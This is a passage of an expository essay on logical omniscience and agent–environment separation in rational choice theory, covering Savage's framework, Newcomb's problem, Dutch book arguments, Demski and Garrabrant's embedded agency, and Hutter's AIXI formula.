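# Logical omniscience and the separation of agent from environment in models of rational choice

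## The agent as a player outside the game

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In most formal models of rational choice in philosophy, economics and statistics, the agent has beliefs of varying strength and preferences about outcomes. It picks the option that, given its beliefs, best satisfies its preferences on average.

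Models of rational choice usually rest on two assumptions, which often go unstated. The first, logical omniscience, is that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it never has to work anything out. The second, separation, is that the agent stands outside its environment (whatever receives its actions and returns what it observes) and interacts with it only through fixed channels. People satisfy neither assumption, since they make arithmetic mistakes and live inside the world they are trying to change. Building a small model helps show where the assumptions enter.

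### States, acts and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone planning a long walk who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The two *acts* are taking it and leaving it. A *state* is a possible condition outside the walker's control that affects how an act turns out, here rain or no rain. An *outcome* is a result the walker cares about, such as being wet.

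| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry and free (utility 10) |

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability; this walker is 60% confident of rain. A utility is a number for how strongly the walker favours an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the walker's credence that the act will lead to it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

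The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet less, and the utilities of being encumbered, wet and free are 4, 2 and 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

The standard rule for updating credences on new evidence is conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps. The agent first sets to zero the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. For example, the walker might own a barometer and start with a credence of 0.5 in rain with a falling reading, 0.1 in rain with a steady reading, 0.1 in dry weather with a falling reading and 0.3 in dry weather with a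 steady one, so that rain still totals 0.6. If the reading turns out to be steady, both "falling" possibilities go to zero and the remaining 0.1 and 0.3 scale up to 0.25 and 0.75. On the original utilities, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7.5, against 5 for taking it. Conditionalisation always preserves the ratios between the credences of the remaining possibilities, so dry weather with a steady reading is still three times as probable as rain with a steady reading.

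The first step, which assigns zero probability to the possibilities that conflict with the evidence, assumes that the walker knows which ones conflict. Working this out is trivial with a barometer, but it is most of the work of updating when a scientific theory's predictions take a year to compute.

### Savage's acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility theory its best-known general form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), which explains the framework with an omelette. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, but no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a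 five-egg omelette if it is rotten, but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing the egg away yields a five-egg omelette in either case, but wastes the sixth egg if it was good.

If two acts had the same consequences in every state, Savage argues, there would be no point in counting them as two. An act therefore *is* its list of consequences, or, formally, a function *f* that attaches an outcome *f(s)* to each state *s*. Its expected utility is

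$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where *P(s)* is the agent's credence in the state and *u* is the utility of the outcome. All of the agent's uncertainty sits in *P*. The formula has no term for doubt about *f(s)*. The cook can wonder whether the egg is rotten, but cannot wonder what breaking a rotten egg into the bowl would yield, because that pairing of state with outcome is part of what defines the act.

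Savage anticipated the objection that a cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. He replied that there are then four states instead of two, because the egg is good or rotten and one bad egg does or does not spoil the dish. He thought it obvious that this solution works in full generality, though a thorough analysis "might not be trivial". The solution treats any uncertainty about how the world works as uncertainty about which state is the actual one. If it is applied everywhere, each state specifies what the environment returns for every sequence of actions the agent might take.

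Dividing the world into states works for eggs because both answers to the cook's question describe a way the world could be. Mathematics is harder to fit in. Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about include the complete decimal expansion of π, which he flags as anomalous because anyone could in principle settle it by thinking hard enough. A cook who divides the states by the ten-thousandth digit of π gets ten states, nine of which are impossible. Savage accepted in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", meaning those that a proof or calculation could settle. Such a person would therefore know the ten-thousandth digit of π.

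The framework handles time in much the same way. If the omelette may fail and leave the cook needing another breakfast, the act "break into bowl" should be split into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A series of decisions then becomes a single choice of a policy, a rule that gives the next action for every history of actions and observations. Savage, one of the theory's founders, called this the "Look before you leap" principle and admitted that it is "utterly ridiculous" at the extreme, where a person settles on one plan for a whole life. Nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He proposed applying the theory only to "small worlds", problems that someone has cut down until the principle fits, and left the cutting down to judgement and experience.

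The framework also separates the agent from its environment, though less conspicuously. States, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes them, are the features of the world that the agent has no control over and is uncertain about. Acts are functions defined on the states, so "I will take the umbrella" is not part of any state, and the agent has no credence in it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this arrangement dualistic because it puts propositions about the world in one domain and the agent's acts in another, about which the agent has no credences. The agent must also rank every function from states to outcomes, including ones that nobody could perform. The encyclopedia's example is an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

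In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative that puts acts, states and outcomes into a single collection of propositions and lets the agent have credences about all of them, including its own acts.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the standard picture with Alexei, a character playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function that takes in button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind. Since he may not know which game he is playing, he must hold every game it could be.

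Four things are true of Alexei:

- He is unsure only which game he is playing. His uncertainty is empirical, about which of several possible worlds is the actual one. Given any particular deterministic game, he knows what every sequence of button presses would put on the screen.
- He seeks information only to rule games out. He may press a button to see what happens, but never in order to change the way he thinks.
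- He does not think about himself. The game is what he is trying to optimise, and the brain he plays it with is no part of the problem.
- He treats himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom, with no parts that could alter over time and no subroutines to worry about.

Alexei closely resembles Savage's ideal person. The possible games are the states, his policies are the acts, and he knows the outcome of each policy in each game. Demski and Garrabrant present AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, as the formal version of Alexei.

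Emmy, the second character, is playing real life, and she is part of the world she acts on. Alexei chooses among inputs to a function, but Emmy has only an environment that includes her, and which action she takes is one more fact about that environment. She will take just one action, so it is unclear what it means to call it better than the ones she never takes. She is also smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This undermines the usual account of learning, in which an agent starts with many complete hypotheses and narrows them down, because Emmy cannot hold even one. And because she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can alter herself, for better or worse. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded* and agents like Alexei *dualistic*. Other writers call agents like Alexei *Cartesian*, though *separate* is the plainest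 word.

Demski and Garrabrant write that Alexei's properties are "partially made possible" by the clean separation between him and his game. "Partially" is right, because separation alone does not make an agent logically omniscient. A chess player is as separate from the game as Alexei is from his. The player is not one of the pieces, sees the whole position, acts only by moving, and knows the rules perfectly, but may still have no idea whether White has a forced win. Demski and Garrabrant therefore have to stipulate separately that Alexei is "very smart" to give him knowledge of every game. Separation allows an agent to be larger than the game, so nothing in the set-up prevents Alexei from holding all of it in his head, whereas Emmy's size does prevent her.

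### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers encountered one of Emmy's difficulties in Newcomb's problem, decades before she was introduced. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a version in which a player can take either a blue box, whose contents are hidden, or both that box and a transparent one that holds £1,000. The night before, a demon scanned the player's brain and predicted the choice. It put £1,000,000 in the blue box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Its predictions for earlier players have almost always been correct.

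| | Million in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by £1,000 in each column, but this style of argument is sound only if the states in the decision table are independent of the acts. A student might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when it depends on whether she studies. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what kind of independence the argument requires.

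Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, meaning that learning which act the agent performs should not change the credence in any state. The demon's prediction is not independent of the act in this sense. They therefore weight each outcome by the credence in the state *given the act*, and so judge an act by what it indicates. Suppose the player is 95% confident that the prediction is right, and that utility is proportional to money. Taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these sums, taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the demon's reliability exceeds 50.05%.

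Causal decision theorists require only that the acts have no causal influence on the states, and they judge an act by what it brings about. The demon either filled the box last night or left it empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. Let *x* be the player's credence that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000*x*, and taking both is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever *x* is, so the player should take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the contrast between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which help to produce one.

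One-boxers point out that earlier players who took one box nearly always left with a million, while those who took two nearly always left with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the players who took one box did better because they were offered better options. In the same way, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make them rich. Two-boxers also imagine a trusted friend who has seen inside the blue box. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise taking both boxes. Some causal decision theorists concede that anyone who expects to meet the demon should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the demon detects that disposition, but they maintain that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. The debate has continued for more than fifty years without consensus.

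Problems like Newcomb's can arise without a brain-scanning demon, since people often think alike. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, noticed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure. Each of two isolated players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other is cooperating too. Demski and Garrabrant trace such cases to the agent's being smaller than its environment, which leaves room there for copies or near-copies of the agent. These cases don't arise for Alexei, provided nobody chose his game after studying how he plays. The game receives only his button presses, so his choices are no evidence about which game it is. Under those conditions, if state and act together determine the outcome, the evidential and causal formulas give the same number for every act,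 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The numbers can differ once facts about the agent reach the environment by some route other than its actions.

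## What logical omniscience requires

Suppose Alexei's next game has a single button. If he presses it, he wins £10 if the quintillionth decimal digit of π is even and loses £10 if that digit is odd. If he doesn't press it, he neither wins nor loses money. Alexei has read the rules and knows they are true, and nobody has studied how he plays.

An ordinary player of the same game understands what π is and owns a textbook with a method for computing it to any number of places. She has no empirical uncertainty left. The rules leave nothing to chance and the digit is the same in every possible world, so pressing has the same result in every world where the rules hold. But she still doesn't know whether to press. Her uncertainty is *logical*, meaning that it concerns what follows from things she already knows, and only a very long calculation would settle it. Alexei, who is logically omniscient,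 doesn't need the calculation.

### Three forms of the assumption

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, usually treats knowing as ruling out possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but can't see whether there is also a dog, which never barks. Two worlds fit her information, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a hen, because both worlds contain one, but not whether there is a dog. In general, an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world that fits the agent's information.

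The definition leads to logical omniscience because it does not require the agent to do any reasoning. Suppose Zoe knows *p*, and *p* entails *q*. Then *q* is true in every possible world where *p* is true, including every world she has not ruled out, so she counts as knowing *q* however hard the proof is. Likewise, if the quintillionth digit is even, it is even in every world the player has not ruled out, so the player counts as knowing that it is even.

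Logicians call a rule of this kind a closure condition. Jago (2006) lists seven in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, of which closure under entailment is the strongest. Some of the others sound quite reasonable, such as closure under known implication, which requires only that someone who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, also knows *q*. A calculation of the digit is a chain of small steps, each of which a schoolchild could check. Under this condition, if the player knows the first line and knows that each line implies the next, she also knows the second line, the third, and eventually the digit, however many steps there are and however long they take.

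Bayesian theory states the assumption in terms of credences. One axiom of probability gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and another makes the probabilities of incompatible alternatives add up. It follows that logically equivalent claims get equal credence, and that nobody may be less confident of a consequence than of what it follows from. If *A* entails *B*, then *B* is equivalent to "either *A*, or *B* without *A*", so

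$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \ge P(A).$$

The parity of a digit of π is, strictly speaking, a fact of arithmetic and not of pure logic. But the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π together entail the digit, so the inequality requires a player who is certain of both to be certain of the digit too. Most people would give "even" a credence of one half, which breaks the rules.

This version also covers claims the agent is unsure of, whereas the epistemic version covers only what she knows. Suppose the digit is even, and the player is 70% confident that the rules she has read are real and 30% confident that the button is a dummy. Her credence that pressing will pay must be 0.7. An ordinary person, unsure whether the digit is even, would halve it to 0.35.

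Models of agents build the assumption into their description of the environment. They represent an environment by its complete input-output behaviour, which for the game is two lines. The first gives the result of leaving the button alone, which is nothing. The second gives the result of pressing it, which is either gaining £10 or losing £10. The second line can't be "£10 if the digit is even", because that is a rule for finding the result. The models assume that the agent knows every line for every environment it considers possible, or the exact probabilities if the environment is random.

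An agent with such tables could still be very bad at number theory, since it needs no opinion about theorems that don't affect any result. But its tables also cover environments that don't exist and sequences of actions it will never take. Closure under entailment gives an agent these tables only if it also knows the rule each environment follows. If it knows a program and its input, for example, closure gives it the output, because the program and input together entail the output.

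### What the assumption leaves open

A logically omniscient agent may not know which environment is actual. If a coin toss decides whether Alexei plays the original game or a second one in which the button pays on odd digits, he knows what pressing would do in each game but not which one he is playing. The ordinary player, if told how the coin fell, would know which game she is playing but still not what pressing the button would do.

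With a perfect memory, she could recall the whole textbook and every digit she had ever worked out, but if she had stopped at the hundredth digit, she still wouldn't know the quintillionth. A logically omniscient agent could have a poor memory for events. It might forget the rules of the game, and so no longer know what pressing does, but it would still know the digit.

Realisability, the assumption that the agent gives positive probability to the true environment, is also separate from logical omniscience. Alexei might be sure that he faces one of the two games when in fact the button is connected to nothing. He would then know exactly what each of his hypotheses predicts, but none of them would be true. The ordinary player satisfies realisability, since her only hypothesis is the true one, but she can't tell what it predicts.

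### Hintikka and the defensible

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is the founding text of modern epistemic logic, noticed the problem straight away. He wrote that we can't infer that someone knows *q* merely because *q* follows from something he knows, since he "may fail to see that p entails q". Hintikka kept the rules but took them to show which denials of knowledge are *indefensible*, not that people know all the consequences of what they know. If someone could be shown, by an argument he would be willing to accept, that *q* follows from what he says he knows, it would be irrational for him to keep saying that he doesn't know whether *q*.

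The reading suits a person who has overlooked a three-line proof. The player's case is different, because she would die before she finished checking the argument by hand. If "an argument he would accept" means one the person could actually take in, her "I don't know" is defensible, and the logic is wrong about her.

Jago makes the same point about sentences too long for any physical agent to parse. He adds that an intuitionist, who rejects some classical forms of proof, won't accept certain arguments whatever their length. The definition also leaves out some things that almost anyone will accept with little or no argument. For example, Hintikka's logic doesn't count the fact that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once among the things everyone knows, because it isn't a truth of logic.

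The obvious repair is to require only that a proof exists, regardless of what the person would accept. The definition then fits the logic exactly but is useless as a defence, because calling the player's ignorance indefensible would mean only that there is a proof of the digit, which nobody had doubted. Roderick Chisholm raised this charge of circularity in 1963. Max Hocutt developed it in 1972, complaining that this left only ordinary logic applied to sentences that happen to be about knowledge.

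By 1975 Hintikka had changed his position and was presenting the problem as a conflict between four claims: that people know whatever is true in all the worlds they can't rule out; that they sometimes fail to know a consequence of what they know; that logical truths are true in every possible world; and that every world a person can't rule out is logically possible. He rejected the last claim, because a world can look possible to someone who hasn't reasoned far enough to find the contradiction in it. This seems to me a better account of the player, to whom both "even" and "odd" look possible, but it doesn't defend the assumption of omniscience, because the agent it describes isn't omniscient.

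A more cautious defence says that the logic describes *implicit* knowledge, which is everything contained in an agent's information, whether or not the agent can work it out. Awareness logics, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, then define explicit knowledge of a claim as implicit knowledge of it plus awareness of it. This is a fair way to keep the logic, since nobody expects agents to answer questions from their implicit knowledge. But pressing the button amounts to answering a question, and the player can act only on what she has worked out.

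In the same spirit, *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) attributes some ignorance to a failure to understand the subject. It adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who had views on whether England could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. He was therefore ignorant of whether England could avoid a *nuclear* war with France, and even of the tautology that it either could or could not. In the paper's logic, an agent is ignorant of whether a claim is true if the agent doesn't grasp its topic, or if the claim is true in some of the agent's worlds and false in others. This explains William's ignorance but not the player's. She grasps π, digits and evenness, and if her worlds obey arithmetic, the digit is the same in all of them, so by this definition she isn't ignorant.

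### What kind of idealisation?

Defenders of logical omniscience often say that it is an idealisation, and that every formal theory needs some. In two papers from the 1990s, Stalnaker asked what kind of idealisation it is. Some idealisations are simplifications, as when physicists leave out friction to show other forces more clearly. Others are norms, as when moralists describe a saint to give people something to aim at. A good argument for using one kind may not support using the other.

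Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, takes the first approach. She treats epistemic logic as descriptive and compares its idealised knowers with the idealised models of science. The comparison suggests asking whether what the idealisation leaves out is small enough to ignore for the purpose at hand, and often it is. For example, it does no harm to treat a statistician as logically omniscient when she tosses a coin twenty times to decide between two hypotheses about its bias, because the logical relations between those hypotheses and the possible results are plain to anyone who understands the set-up.

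The assumption of logical omniscience leaves out the difficulty of reasoning, which is the whole problem in the digit game. Stalnaker made the more general point that deductively omniscient agents have no use for deductive reasoning, so the assumption distorts every situation in which somebody reasons.

Stalnaker also doubted that the counterexamples were as clear as they looked. Schwarz develops this doubt in *Logical omniscience*, a blog post from 2026. "Credence" is a technical term, so we don't simply observe that people have middling credences in mathematical truths; we observe them saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" and making bad moves at chess. The remarks can be about words. Someone strolling in a T-shirt may say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't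 know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

I doubt that the player's logical uncertainty can be treated as ordinary uncertainty about language, namely about which numeral the phrase "the quintillionth digit of π" picks out. She knows what each word in the phrase means and how the words combine. Those facts, together with arithmetic, determine the numeral, so if she doesn't know which one it is, she has still failed to draw a logical consequence.

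Schwarz agrees that the hard cases survive this treatment. His best example is a chess move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain that the bishop can move to a certain square, that the player then has two possible replies, and that both lead to mate. The player already had all this information but hadn't put it together, so Schwarz calls the problem a failure of access rather than ignorance. He thinks the standard Bayesian model wrongly treats everything an agent knows as instantly available, and he is unsure whether any simple model can do better. He also doubts that impossible worlds help. If the player gave some credence to a situation in which the move was safe, it seems wrong to say either that the bishop couldn't move in that situation or that the threat didn't matter.

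The digit of π fits this diagnosis a little awkwardly. Every step of the calculation would be as familiar to the player as the bishop's move, but she would have to calculate the digit rather than find it in her memory.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences ought to obey the probability axioms, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is based on betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain will pay up to £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it rains, and up to £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets for £5.50 each, she spends £11 and gets back £10.

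The same reasoning appears to show that anyone who is unsure of a logical truth is irrational. Suppose the quintillionth digit is even, and the player's credence is split equally between even and odd. She will pay £4 for a ticket that pays £10 if the digit is odd. That ticket pays in no possible world, so she is certain to lose £4. If the digit is odd, she is certain to lose the same amount on a ticket for "even". Anyone who is less than certain of a logical truth gives some credence to a falsehood, so there is a price at which she would buy a worthless ticket.

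The argument needs three premises:

1. An agent with credence *p* in a claim will pay any amount below £10*p* for a ticket worth £10 if the claim is true.
2. Credences that commit an agent to bets which lose in every possible world are irrational.
3. The worlds that count as possible here are those in which logic and arithmetic hold.

People have attacked the first premise on many grounds. For example, some people dislike gambling, and a sensible player might refuse a ticket on a digit of π because she suspects the seller has calculated it. Defenders usually answer that the bets only illustrate a fault already present in the credences. In the rain case, the fault is that the bettor values a guaranteed £10 at more than £10. She could discover this by adding two numbers, and the bookmaker can exploit it without knowing anything about the weather. In the digit case, the bookmaker has to know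 the digit to know which ticket to sell, so the bettor's loss shows only that he has done a calculation she hasn't.

The other two premises have to be taken together because the second is only as plausible as the third makes it. If only the actual world counted, everyone who backed a losing horse would be irrational. Counting every world that is possible in the strictest sense still gives the wrong result. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, and on the usual philosophical view there is no possible world in which they are two different planets. An ancient astronomer who bet that they were different was bound to lose, but he lacked evidence, and nobody would call him irrational. A loss in every world shows a failure of rationality only if the bettor was in a position to foresee it.

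Two 1967 papers applied this to mathematics. Savage had accepted in his book that a logical person can't be uncertain about decidable mathematics, but he now listed this consequence among the difficulties of his theory. He observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply with the theory, even when the computation would cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking rejected the third premise. He argued that the worlds that matter are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, and he built a weaker theory of probability on that idea.

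If we use Hacking's worlds, the player's even split is not a mistake. She has ruled out neither "even" nor "odd", so a ticket on either would pay in some world that is still open to her. Credences of 0.6 in each would still be a mistake, because she knows that a digit can't be both. The Dutch book argument therefore supports the demand that people respect the logical relations they have noticed, but it supports demanding certainty in all logical truths only if we assume that they have noticed all such relations.

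A parallel argument, based on accuracy instead of money, has the same gap. The penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If the digit is even, a credence of 0.5 in "even" has a penalty of 0.25 in every world where arithmetic holds, and a credence of 1 has none. A credence of 1 is therefore guaranteed to be more accurate, but the player hasn't worked out the digit, so for all she knows a credence of 0 could be the one with the guarantee.

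### Is it a norm at all?

Sinan Dogramaci (2018) agrees that the accuracy argument does not by itself support the demand for omniscience. He rejects the demand and proposes norms for reasoning over time, such as revising our credences as we acquire proofs. He also worries that a requirement tied to the worlds a person hasn't ruled out would be empty, since a person might have failed to rule out anything. That seems too quick, because a requirement can demand different things of different people without being empty. A player who has finished and checked the calculation has ruled out "odd", so she violates the requirement if she still splits her credence evenly.

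Declan Smithies argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (2015) that omniscience is a real norm, and that our everyday judgements of rationality are consistent with it and even give us a reason to accept it. He holds that logical facts justify believing them without help from experience. On this view the player has that justification too, although she cannot use it until she has done the work. The view has some appeal, because we think better of reasoners who see more of what follows from their beliefs, and omniscience is the far end of that scale. But Savage's bettor is a problem for using the scale to guide conduct. Someone who spends a fortune on computing to win £10 sees more of what follows from their beliefs, but is surely no more rational for it.

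Mattias Skipper's objection applies even to reasoners who never make a mistake. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues that certainty about logic can conflict with the duty to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. Suppose the player works out the digit correctly, and then a doctor she has every reason to trust tells her she has taken a drug that makes people botch long calculations without noticing. The doctor is mistaken, but the player has no way of knowing that, and it would be dogmatic of her to ignore the warning. If she lowers her credence, though, she is no longer certain of a mathematical truth. Smithies would have her stay certain. Skipper replies that she would then have to regard herself as irrationally lucky, because she would believe she had reasoned correctly when, on her evidence, she probably hadn't.

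The doctor's warning is evidence about the player, and she can take it into account only because she has beliefs about how her own mind works. Alexei's hypotheses are all about games, so a report that his arithmetic is unreliable doesn't count for or against any of them and can't make him less certain of the digit. Logical omniscience is easier to maintain as an ideal for an agent that doesn't model itself.

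## Uncertainty about which environment one is in

Suppose Alexei's screen shows a machine with two buttons, A and B, and he doesn't know which of them pay. Each press pays 1 or 0, and a given button pays the same amount every time. That leaves four possible rules, and Alexei starts with these credences:

| A pays | B pays | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

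Each row is a complete input-output rule for the machine.

If Alexei presses A and gets 1, he rules out (0, 0) and (0, 1), in which A would have returned 0. His credence in (1, 0) rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and his credence in (1, 1) rises from 0.1 to 0.25. He also learns something about B without pressing it, since his credence that B returns 1 falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

Now suppose he has two presses. If he starts with A, it pays with probability 0.4, and he presses it again for a total of 2. If A doesn't pay, pressing it again is pointless, so he tries B, which now pays with probability 0.2/0.6, or one third. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 1.0, while starting with B is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.9. If he had to choose both presses in advance, his best choice would be A twice, which is worth 0.8. The extra 0.2 comes entirely from the case where A fails and B pays.

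When the rules involve chance, a single result may not eliminate any of them, so the agent learns by adjusting its credence in each. Suppose Alexei gives equal credence to a rule on which A pays 90% of the time and one on which it pays 30% of the time. If A pays, he multiplies the two credences by 0.9 and 0.3 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the next press pays nothing, he multiplies these by 0.1 and 0.7 and rescales again, which gives 0.3 and 0.7.

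### The AIXI formula

Marcus Hutter first set out the theory behind AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI does what Alexei does with the buttons, but its table has a row for every computer program. At each step the agent sends an action *a*, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter pictures the agent and environment as separate machines joined by two one-way tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can't read or write.

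The agent lives for *m* steps and wants as much total reward as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice at step *k* in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over programs *q*. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and *U(q, a₁…a_m)* is the string of percepts it produces when it runs *q* on the actions *a₁* to *a_m*. A program counts only if this string matches *o₁r₁…o_mr_m* exactly. The agent has already received the percepts before step *k*, so the sum excludes any program that would have produced different ones. Alexei did the same when he crossed out the rules on which A pays nothing.

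Each surviving program has weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a 13-bit program has an eighth of that. The weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff used this idea in the 1960s to define what is now called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns each output the probability that a universal computer would produce it when running on coin tosses. Hutter traces the prior to Epicurus's maxim that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. The prior includes every program that fits but gives shorter ones more weight. It also covers environments that involve chance, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them.

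The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, maximising over actions alternates with averaging over percepts. For the first of Alexei's two presses, this part of the formula becomes

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{r_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{r_2}\,(r_1+r_2)\,P(\text{rules that return } r_1, r_2 \text{ for } a_1, a_2).$$

Suppose the agent presses A first (*a₁* = A). If the first reward is 1, the best second press is A again, which contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the first reward is 0, the best second press is B, which contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The total is 1.0, as before. The maximisation over *a₂* comes after the sum over *r₁*, so the agent can choose a different second action for each first result. If both maximisations came first, the agent would have to commit to both presses at once, and the total would be 0.8.

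Conditionalisation normally ends by dividing by the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. The formula omits this step because dividing every option's value by the same number doesn't change which is best. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) shows a small fault in the formula, which doesn't always maximise expected reward. For instance, a program that stops returning percepts before step *m* never matches a full-length string, so the formula ignores even the rewards the program gives before it stops. Leike calculates the value one step at a time instead.

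### Where the formula assumes omniscience

The assumption of logical omniscience is in the condition under the last sum, *U(q, a₁…a_m) = o₁r₁…o_mr_m*. To tell whether a program meets this condition, the agent has to know what the program returns for the actions it has taken and for all the actions it might take later. Hutter observes that if the environment is a deterministic program, its future percepts "can be computed", and he treats only the program's identity as unknown. The formula has no term for the computation this takes. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that predicting an environment can take a great deal of computation even when its description is short.

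The assumption matters for learning as well as for planning. If the ordinary player in the digit game doesn't know whether her button pays on an even digit or an odd one, she can infer from a win that it will pay again, but not which program it follows, whereas Alexei would know the program at once. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that someone who doesn't know the consequences of a hypothesis can't tell how much credit to give it for a successful prediction.

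Hutter remarks that deductive reasoning is not part of AIXI's architecture, and he would find it interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically when this helps it collect reward. It might well learn to write proofs for a teacher who rewarded them. But it would never need a proof to choose an action, because the formula already gives it the output of every program.

### What is proved about prediction

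The best results concern agents that only predict. A common way to score a prediction is to give it a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it assigned to what happened. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth.

Let *w* be the agent's starting credence in some hypothesis *h*, and let *h(e)* be the probability that *h* gives to the whole sequence of observations *e*. The agent's own probability for *e* is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so it is at least *w* × *h(e)*. Taking logarithms gives

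$$-\log_2 P(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

If the agent starts with a credence of one eighth in a hypothesis *h*, its total log loss will never exceed that of *h* by more than 3 bits, even after a million observations. With the Solomonoff prior, the agent's loss never exceeds that of a program of length ℓ by more than about ℓ bits. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts. The agent trusts an expert more each time the expert predicts better than it does, so it ends up copying a consistently better expert before the difference in their losses exceeds the bound.

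This bound holds for any sequence of observations, even without realisability, because it compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, however bad they are. Demski and Garrabrant therefore think it is misleading to say that AIXI assumes the world is computable. Only the predictors it is compared with need to be computable.

Realisability gives a much stronger result. Solomonoff proved that if the true environment is computable, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. In the simplest case, where the environment produces a fixed sequence of binary digits, Hutter gives the bound

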